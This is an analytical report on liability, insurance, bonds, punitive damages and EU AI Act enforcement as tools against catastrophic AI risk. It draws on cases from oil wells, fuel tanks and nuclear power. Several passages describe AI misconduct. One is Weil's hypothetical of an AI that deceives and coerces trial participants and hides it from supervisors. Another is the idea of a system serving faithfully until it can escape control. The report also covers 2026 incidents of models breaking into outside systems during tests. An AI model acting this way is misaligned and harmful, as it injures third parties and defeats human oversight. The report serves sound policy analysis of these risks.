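If the insurer never checks the company's precautions, the company saves nothing by taking them. It has even less reason to buy the programme than when it was uninsured and the programme saved it 20 million a year.

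Even the insurer that does not check drives the company out of a business that brings in 120 million and does 200 million of expected harm, because it charges a premium of 200 million. If the business brought in 180 million, it would be worth running with the programme, but only the insurer that checks would make that possible.

A bond works best for a cost that is certain to come and has a known size, such as sealing an exhausted oil well. If sealing costs 100,000 dollars, an owner who has posted a bond of 100,000 gains nothing by walking away, but one who has posted 25,000 gains 75,000. Cash bonds are a poor fit for rare catastrophes because they tie up so much money. If the company could borrow 10 billion dollars at 8% and the deposit earned 4%, the bond would cost it 400 million a year, twice the harm expected without the programme. In practice, a firm that needs a large bond pays a guarantor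 to promise the money, and the guarantor investigates the firm because it can't recover its money from a bankrupt one.

### A bond requirement for Texas drillers

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all its oil and gas producers to post bonds. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set each driller's premium based on its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose to comply late. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these staggered deadlines to compare drillers that already had to post a bond with drillers that did not yet have to.

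Many small firms left when the rule took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that 14.9% of producers quit that year, up from 9.2% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, which earned less than about $27,000 a year, the share rose from 16.5% to 28.3%. Among the largest fifth, it rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller firms that stayed produced about 5% less, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

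Departing firms left the state about 16 unsealed wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such rule, as a comparison.

Some of the improvement came from drillers with the worst records leaving the market rather than from extra care, and nobody measured how much the remaining firms spent on safety. Boomhower also couldn't match blowouts to individual firms, so the fall in blowouts may not have come from the small drillers at all.

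Bonds are often too small to cover cleanup costs. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it examined, bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Texas still had more than 11,000 such wells waiting to be sealed in January 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Six of them belonged to Heritage Standard, a small company that the regulator had ordered to clean up polluted groundwater near Midland and that filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

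A large firm can also sell an old well to a small one before the costs of sealing it come due. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than idle wells that had not been sold, and the gap was widest when the buyer was small. Small firms may run old wells more cheaply and keep them going longer, and wells sold to them were more likely to stay in production. But the pattern also fits large firms shedding liability, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. A bond that rises when a riskier owner takes over would remove much of the advantage of selling to one.

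### Fuel tanks under a state fund and under private insurance

Petrol stations are a better test of whether insurers make firms more careful, because they were covered in two ways that differed mainly in price. From 1988, US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least 1 million dollars of cover for leaks. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and many other states set up public funds. Owners paid about 100 dollars a year for each tank, whatever the tank's condition, and a petrol tax paid for most of the rest.

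By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax. Michigan closed its fund, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states. The table shows the average number of sites per hundred that reported a leak each year.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
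| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per hundred sites than Illinois's, a difference of over a fifth of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up.

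Premiums probably explain it. One large insurer charged 185 dollars a year for a new double-walled tank and 1,850 for a single-walled one over 35 years old, and added 10 to 20% after a leak. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks would save a station about 3,300 dollars a year in premiums, while putting off the work for a year would save only about 2,700, so the owner was better off replacing them at once, whereas under the state funds the owner gained by waiting.

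About as many stations closed in Michigan as in the other two states. But the ones that closed in Michigan had been much leakier than those that closed in Illinois, which explains about half of Michigan's greater improvement compared with Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open, which removed many of their old tanks. Private insurance therefore seems to have affected which stations closed more than how many did, unlike the Texas bonds, which drove out many small firms.

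Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and a 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks may have helped it more than its neighbours. Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think few hid them, because the fine was 11,000 dollars a day, an insurer could cancel the cover, and anyone buying the site would test the soil.

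The state funds could have refused to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but according to an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, they often paid anyway, because owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement and the pollution needed cleaning up. A private insurer has no such reason to be lenient. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) concludes that insurance can get tank owners to take the right amount of care where fines and rules fail, since small firms ignore rules that prescribe precautions and escape fines after a leak by going bankrupt.

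### How US nuclear plants share the bill

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because it has few operators, and its accidents are rare but can be enormous. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a US reactor must accept liability for radioactive damage to the public and, after a severe release, waive most legal defences. Compensation is paid in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes.

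| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Private insurers of the site | 500 million dollars |
| Second | Owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares | Up to 158 million per reactor, 15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, taking the total to about 16.3 billion |
| Above the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

No owner has to pay more than 24.7 million dollars a year per reactor, so collecting the full second layer would take about seven years. No accident has ever required it. The worst US accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about 71 million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average first-layer premium of about 1.1 million dollars in 2025 for a site with one reactor. At that price, the insurers must expect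 to pay out the full 500 million less than once in 450 years per site.

The second layer spreads the reason to be careful across the whole industry. Suppose a reactor could have the 10 billion dollar accident from the worked example. The insurers would pay 500 million, and the owners would pay 100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one at fault. A programme that cuts the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point then saves the owner at fault only 1 million a year in these payments. It saves the owners of the other 94 reactors 94 million and the insurers 5 million. The owner has no reason to spend 50 million a year on the programme for the sake of liability, but the others have every reason to make it do so. (The owner would also lose its reactor, which is probably the stronger motive.)

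American utilities inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979. It sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to examine and grade each plant. The shared payments were probably not the main reason for these inspections, because Congress had introduced the payments in 1975, when each reactor owed at most 5 million dollars, and the inspections began only after the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident had shown every utility that one careless owner could turn regulators and the public against them all.

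Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because without it reactor owners would have to insure against far larger losses or bear them. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than 90 billion dollars of damage to the public, while liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be capped at 47.8 billion. Heyes (2002) argues in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that investors pick the right projects only if they face the full consequences. The Congressional Budget Office measured the subsidy as the difference between the premiums for full and capped cover, and judged it small when the cap was about 10 billion dollars.

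Supporters reply that victims get money they can count on, and sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. If an owner is worth less than 16.3 billion, the cap doesn't reduce what victims could collect from that owner. The cap matters more for rich owners, and for the decision whether to build a reactor at all.

The act treats contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites differently. The government pays all the damages they owe, up to 16.6 billion dollars per accident, so liability alone would give them little reason to be careful. The department can therefore fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

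### Making AI developers answer for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the US system in which surviving insurance companies pay the claims of one that fails.

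In the worked example, suppose the company with 2 billion dollars has four rivals that would split the remaining 8 billion equally. The safety programme costs 50 million and would save each of the five companies 20 million a year, or 100 million in total. But no rival would pay for it alone, and the company's own incentive is the same as before. The scheme improves safety only if the rivals can agree to push the company into buying the programme.

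Friedman expects AI developers that share liability to cooperate. They might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, or insure one another, as many large American law firms do. A law could exempt such agreements from competition rules. To limit moral hazard, the company at fault would normally have to exhaust its own money before the others contributed, so unlike a reactor owner it couldn't pass most of the bill to them. Friedman would allow exceptions, for instance when bankruptcy would hand a developer's staff and technology to a less careful rival.

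One weakness of the proposed formula is that computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care. A developer that bought the programme would still owe the same share of its rivals' bills. AI developers would also find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear utilities did. The utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, whereas a developer that opened its models to a rival's inspectors would give away trade secrets. Outside auditors who report only a verdict would partly solve this problem.

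The pool would also be too small for the worst disasters. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Four rivals worth a trillion dollars each could cover a quarter of that, if the catastrophe left their value intact. They could much more easily cover a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which did about 125 billion dollars of damage. The first developer must also be liable before the others owe anything, so the scheme adds little where courts rarely find developers liable.

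### Whether insurers would watch AI developers

Insurance can make a developer safer if the insurer's checks increase its care more than being covered reduces it. Trout argues that this is most likely for catastrophes that harm third parties, where customers put little pressure on the firm to be careful. Insurers can charge careless firms more, make them bear part of any loss, require precautions as a condition of cover and refuse claims from firms that broke the conditions. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since both reduce the claims they pay.

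Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, are the best-known sceptics. They accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm but point to many cases where it didn't. By Trout's account, some insurers underpriced risks to win customers and failed to work together. Some encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer saves as much on claims when a client successfully conceals an accident as when the client prevents it.

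The fuel tanks were easy to insure. Three states had about 236,000 of them, engineers knew why they leaked, and an insurer could learn a tank's age and material from a form. Frontier AI is harder to insure because it has only a handful of developers, no record of catastrophes that insurers could use to set prices, and models that change every few months. The nuclear industry shares some of these problems, and private insurers cover only the first 500 million dollars of a nuclear accident.

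Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to buy a large amount of insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own together. With a single insurer, no competitor could win business by charging less or inspecting less. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because its money would never leave the group and no outsider would check anything. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in compulsory insurance but did not fund the research.

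Little insurance against AI catastrophes is available. In October 2025, Friedman described commercial cover for them as something that might become available. Two months later, Trout wrote that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and that a specialised insurer was unlikely to appear unless the law created demand for it. As long as that holds, a developer can insure itself against ordinary claims but not against losses that would bankrupt it, and no insurer has a reason to examine how it manages the risk of those losses.

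Requiring insurance before anyone wants to sell it can push governments into providing it at prices that don't reward care. This happened when federal rules required insurance for fuel tanks. States set up funds that charged every owner the same, and in Michigan careful owners began paying less than careless ones only after about six years, by which time the fund had become insolvent. A government that required catastrophe insurance for AI would face the same pressure to provide it cheaply, with far more money at stake.

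## When no payment can make good the harm

Insurance, bonds and shared liability supply money after an accident, so they help only if money can repair the damage and someone is left to receive it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The same filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A larger insurance industry would help with losses too big for today's insurers, but not with extinction.

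### What counts as uncompensable

Harm is uncompensable if no payment could make it good, either because of the kind of harm it is or because no victim is left to claim or no court is left to hear the claim. Three other problems look similar. Harm is unaffordable if whoever caused it has too little money to pay for it, as when a company with 2 billion dollars causes a 10 billion dollar accident. A richer defendant could pay. Harm is uninsurable if no insurer will cover it, though a rich enough firm could still pay. Harm is hard to prove if victims can't show who caused it, which better evidence would solve.

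One disaster can have several of these problems at once.

| Harm | Can money replace what was lost? | Is anyone left to claim? | Could a court collect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One death | Not for the person who died | Yes, the family | Usually |
| A ruined ecosystem | Partly, where people can restore it | Yes, if the law lets someone sue for it | Up to the firm's assets |
| An engineered pandemic that kills a million people | Not for the dead | Yes, if they can show who caused it | A small part |
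| Human extinction, or permanent loss of control over AI | No | Nobody, or nobody a court could help | No |

No payment can compensate a person for their own death, but courts regularly decide cases about deaths. US regulatory agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules. A company that had to pay that much for each death would have a reason to prevent deaths, whoever received the money. Similarly, when pollution ruins an ecosystem, no payment can bring back an extinct species, but a court can still make the polluter pay for the loss.

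At 10 million dollars per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause 10 trillion dollars of harm, nearly twelve times what OpenAI was worth in March 2026. The damages would be unaffordable and the pandemic would probably be hard to trace, but the courts could survive it. After extinction, nobody could collect damages. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might still be alive, but no court could enforce a judgment against whoever or whatever held power.

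The law professor Gabriel Weil uses a broader category, "practically non-compensable" harm, which covers any harm for which nobody could sue or collect the money, including a pandemic whose damages would be too large to pay. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the most that insurance policies now cover at around 10 billion dollars, or about a thousand deaths. He also pointed out that US damages for deaths are low and leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. On a literal reading, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because there would be no hospital bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doesn't expect a court to go that far, but he wants legislators to change the rule.

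### How damages and fines fail

Damages can be paid only if there is a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant with money, and extinction removes all three. If the accident in the worked example ended in extinction, the company would expect to pay nothing with or without the safety programme, so liability would give it no reason to spend 50 million a year.

An AI company's owners would have something to lose from human extinction, but very little compared with everyone else. For a company worth 852 billion dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 852,000 dollars, leaving aside the value its owners place on their own lives and families. At 10 million dollars a life, the same chance is an expected loss of 80 billion dollars for the world's 8 billion people.

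A regulator can fine a company for a breach alone, provided an official notices it in time. The right fine doesn't grow with the harm the breach could cause, so the 250 million dollar fine from earlier would work as well for a breach that risks extinction as for one that risks an oil spill.

The difficulty is finding breaches before they cause harm. If an official discovers after a chemical leak that the factory lacked a safety valve, other factories can still learn from the fine, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it. Some breaches also leave officials no time to act. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't take them back, so an inspector who visits once a year will probably arrive too late.

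### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers create catastrophic risks which other people bear, and that courts can't charge for a catastrophe once it has happened. He proposes collecting the money earlier. He assumes that some of these risks also show up in near misses, which are events that do little harm but reveal a risk of far greater harm, and that a court hearing a case about one can estimate how much worse it might have been. If so, the court can add the expected cost of the catastrophe to the award as punitive damages.

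His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer 100,000 dollars of harm each, or 10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars on average. The expected cost of that risk is

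0.002 × 1 trillion = 2 billion dollars

so each participant would receive 20 million in punitive damages on top of the 100,000. That is a strange windfall for the participants, and the abstract of Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

The award is the right size only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the trial had just a 10% chance of going wrong in a way that led to a lawsuit, the developer expected to pay 200 million for a risk valued at 2 billion. To correct this, the court has to divide the 2 billion by that 10% chance and award 20 billion, which is the textbook rule for lawsuits that seldom succeed.

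Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that can do this. A claimant's punitive damages are

*N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected uncompensable harm, *C*ₚ is the claimant's own loss and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all the injuries. An injury with little connection to the catastrophe therefore brings a smaller award. In the example, the formula gives 20 billion if *C*ₜ means the compensable harm the developer should have expected at the start, but 2 billion if it means the harm the system actually did. Weil describes *C*ₜ in both ways, and the choice matters a great deal when near misses are rare.

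In the main worked example, suppose near misses are ten times as common as the 10 billion dollar accident, so their yearly chance is 20% without the safety programme and 10% with it. The company should pay 1 billion dollars for each near miss. Buying the programme cuts its expected payments from 200 million to 100 million dollars a year, so the company buys it. Even the company with 2 billion dollars, which declined the programme under ordinary strict liability, would buy it, because it can pay for a near miss.

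### Whether near misses will come

Punitive damages can cover harms far above the insurable maximum only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With ten, the limit is ten times the maximum. If insurance stops at 10 billion dollars, those limits are 10 trillion and 100 billion. A pandemic that kills a million people is just within the higher limit. Extinction, at 80 quadrillion dollars, would need 8 million near misses for every extinction event.

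This also means the proposal works worst when the danger is greatest. If a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a near miss is certain, the award is $80 billion, which Alphabet could pay. If the chance is one in 10,000, the award is $8 trillion, which nobody could pay. Weil accepts that the near-miss award would also be uncollectable if the risk were large enough.

Weil notes that an AI system aware of its situation might also give no warning, serving its users faithfully until it had a real chance of escaping human control. He still expects some near misses, from systems with narrow or short-term goals and from failed attempts to take over. For the threat of liability to work, developers only have to expect near misses, and ideally they would take enough care to prevent them.

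There is now some evidence that warnings of a kind are common. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But these events came from systems that were caught, so we can't infer from them how often a system that hides its aims would slip up, and a warning would be most valuable with such a system.

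### Whether a court could estimate the risk

Few people agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. If one expert tells the clinical trial jury that the chance was 0.02% and another says it was 2%, the award could be 200 million or 20 billion, depending on which one the jury believes.

Weil replies that the jury has to decide only what risk a reasonable developer would have seen in one system at the time of deployment, not whether AI will destroy humanity. How the system failed is evidence of that risk, though the jury shouldn't raise its estimate merely because something went wrong. Researchers could also test the model and estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would try if it could. A 5% chance of being capable and a 1% chance of trying give a combined risk of 0.05%, or an expected loss of $500 million from a $1 trillion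 catastrophe. The total across routes is a minimum, since researchers will miss some.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler method, in which damages rise by a fixed formula with the number of warning signs in a case. This would leave juries less discretion. Weil objects that the formula looks arbitrary and that many of the signs can't be judged with a simple yes or no.

He also argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. The argument fails when the developer can't pay the larger awards. If the company with 2 billion dollars is equally likely to face an award of 500 million or 3.5 billion, the average award is 2 billion, but the company expects to pay only 1.25 billion.

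Weil's best reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing the system fail. That is true, but some policies can work with a much rougher estimate than others. An official who requires a programme costing 50 million dollars a year only has to judge that it prevents more harm than that. Under Weil's proposal, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the damages ten times too high.

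### Whether firms would remove the warnings and leave the danger

A company that pays for near misses can save money by preventing only the near misses. Suppose it can buy a filter for 10 million dollars a year that stops 80% of them, for example by training its model not to commit the petty frauds that lead to lawsuits. The filter doesn't change the chance of the 10 billion dollar accident. The table shows the company's yearly cost in millions of dollars, ignoring the small actual losses.

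| What the company buys | Every award is 1 billion | Awards rise as near misses get rarer, rich company | Awards rise as near misses get rarer, company with 2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Filter only | 50 | 210 | 90 |
| Programme only | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Both | 80 | 160 | 100 |

With a fixed award, the company buys only the filter, which leaves the danger in place. Weil's formula is meant to solve this problem by dividing the whole expected harm of the catastrophe among the near misses that remain. With the filter alone, near misses are five times rarer and each costs 5 billion, so a rich company gains nothing from the filter and buys the programme. The company with 2 billion can't pay 5 billion, so it still buys only the filter. A developer that removed every near miss would pay nothing. The formula also assumes that the court knows how rare near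 misses have become, but the developer holds those records.

### Whether American law would allow it

Weil thinks plaintiffs in an AI case could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that US courts usually require for punitive damages. Constitutional due process also limits how far these damages can exceed the compensation. In Weil's example, the theory requires punitive damages of 200 times the compensation. If a court allowed ten times, the punitive award would be 100 million dollars, a twentieth of that amount.

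Weil answers, much as Polinsky and Shavell did in 1998, that compensation alone can deter too little even without malice. Some precedents support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. State courts could drop the malice requirement themselves. Because the constitutional concern is partly about fair notice, he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy it.

Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal, since they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell either. When legislators have changed liability law, they have nearly always made suing harder. He has more hope for a time when politicians are frightened enough to consider banning large models, since making developers pay for the risk would then look moderate by comparison. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil on the proposal in February 2026, so he had not given it up.

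### The break-ins of 2026

AI models from several developers got into the real computer systems of outside organisations during tests in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Meta's statement in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). These incidents look like the near misses Weil had in mind, in which the losses are small but the cause may be serious.

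A court that followed Weil would struggle to set the amount of damages. Suppose an intrusion cost the victim 1 million dollars to clean up. If the jury thought the test had carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a 1 trillion dollar catastrophe, it would add 10 million dollars. If it thought the chance was one in 1,000, it would add 1 billion. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth.

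The lawyers would also argue over whether the same precautions would prevent both the intrusion and a catastrophe. In the cases Anthropic assessed, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models also lacked the safeguards that ship with released versions. The developer's expert would say that a correct network setting prevents a repeat and has little to do with any catastrophe. The victim's expert would say that the developer had failed to contain a model it knew to be dangerous, which is how a catastrophe might begin. Both could be right, and the size of the award would depend on how much the precautions against the two harms overlap.

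Plaintiffs in the actual lawsuits have asked for much less money. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of gains from the conduct, and 2,500 dollars per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be 200,000 dollars. Penalties for 20,000 violations would equal one year's cost of the safety programme. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading users about its testing, so a court might count far more than 80 violations. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out.

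Two suits by nonprofits also focus on court orders. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face and asked the court to prevent a repeat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In November several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks an order against the companies.

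Large awards could also have made these events harder to discover. Anthropic found three of its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and published the results. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If each discovery could cost a developer a billion dollars, its lawyers would advise it to search and publish less. Weil's proposal would therefore need a separate duty to look for and report incidents, with a fine for failing to do so.

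### Orders, licences and personal penalties

Besides making developers pay through fines and liability, the law can let a regulator order a developer to stop a release or refuse it a licence, and it can punish executives personally. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for orders as well as fines.

The argument for these powers is that a developer can rationally pay any price lower than its expected gain. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making 100 billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer expects to gain 50 billion, while the rest of the world expects to lose 80 billion on the figures used earlier. A fine would have to exceed 50 billion to stop the release, whereas an order would stop it whatever the gain, as long as the developer obeys.

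An order also requires less precise knowledge of the risk than a near-miss award does. Suppose holding a model back for six months would cost society 20 billion dollars, and the feared catastrophe would cost 10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. An official who thinks the reduction is between 1 and 5 points can order the delay without a better estimate.

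The same delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in four million. This is an argument for orders to stop a model, but also a serious objection to them, because an official could probably justify stopping almost any model with a number that small. Orders therefore need limits, such as a fixed expiry date and a statement of what evidence would lift them. A coalition of Republican state attorneys general took roughly this approach in 2026 when it called on OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests until the company showed that it could run them responsibly, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The coalition had not sued, so this was a demand and not an order.

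Personal penalties matter because a company's fine barely affects the executive who makes the decision. An executive who owns 1% of a company gains $100 million if an early release adds $10 billion to its value, and loses $2.5 million if the company pays a $250 million fine. The threat of prison isn't diluted in this way. But prosecution, like damages, is impossible after extinction, so the offence has to be something that happens earlier, such as lying to an inspector or ignoring a stop order. Such penalties could also make executives so cautious that they hold back useful products, or lead them to avoid learning anything that would make them guilty.

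Weil objects to rules mainly because regulators don't know what safe practice is. He argues that no rules short of a global ban above some level of capability could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable systems. Friedman, writing in Lawfare, adds that officials may understand a system only after the technology has moved on. A rule that applies to models above a certain size, for instance, may soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous.

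This objection is strong against an official who tells engineers how to build a model, but weaker against one who can refuse a release, because the developer can be required to show that the model is safe and the official only has to judge the evidence. If nobody yet knows how to show that, though, the official must either refuse every model or accept poor evidence. Weil would turn to approval before release if near misses proved unlikely, but he distrusts a yes-or-no decision by the government. He would prefer a licence that states how much insurance a developer must carry, so that an insurer has to be convinced too. For the worst cases this may still amount to the government saying no, because if Anthropic is right that insurers couldn't cover a catastrophe, a requirement to insure against one in full would be a ban.

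Neither approach extends beyond the country that adopts it. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that development may move to countries with weaker laws, and that governments running their own AI projects would hardly respond to lawsuits. He suggests treaties under which courts enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would let courts collect damages from a foreign developer that could pay, but if a foreign developer ignored a stop order, only its own government could stop it.

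## What the AI laws now on the books threaten, in money

The EU, California and New York have passed laws under which frontier developers can be fined, and the EU can also order a model off the market. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive makes it easier to sue the makers of harmful software. The fines are definite enough to compare with what a developer would gain by breaking the rules.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

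The AI Act's maximum fines depend on the breach. Each is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A practice the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation | 35 million euros | 7% |
| Most other duties of companies that make or use AI systems | 15 million euros | 3% |
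| Misleading the authorities about an AI system | 7.5 million euros | 1% |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 15 million euros | 3% |

*CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's chapter on penalties, lists the 7% and 3% maximum fines for AI systems. Every frontier model is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many different tasks, so its developer mostly faces the 3% maximum for models. The 7% maximum applies only if one of the developer's products does something the Act bans. The bans expanded on 2 December 2026 to include systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

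*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a model developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. A developer can therefore be fined as much for refusing to answer as for the breach the answer would reveal. The developer may respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

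For breaches of the rules on AI systems, a start-up's maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, has no such concession. A start-up with 4 million euros in turnover would owe at most 120,000 euros for breaking most rules on AI systems, but breaking the rules on general-purpose models could bring a fine of up to 15 million euros, which it couldn't pay.

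The Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys a decision about a product it sells that runs on its own model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*). At the maximum rate, a company would take about seven months to owe as much as a fine of 3% of annual turnover. The daily charge enforces the rules on products, such as the duty to label AI-generated images, and not the duties of model providers.

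### Powers to examine and stop a model

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it appoint independent experts and request access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a more detailed regulation from July 2026, adds model weights and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs, so that the developer can't see how officials tested the model.

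The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, sometimes before they finish an investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. Asked about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

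Such an order can cost a developer more than the maximum fine, which is 3% of yearly turnover. A developer that earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU would lose 5% of its yearly turnover if it had to leave that market for three months. But the order would also take the model away from European businesses that rely on it, so developers may doubt that the Commission would issue one.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, officials asked some of the most advanced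 developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Officials also asked over 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

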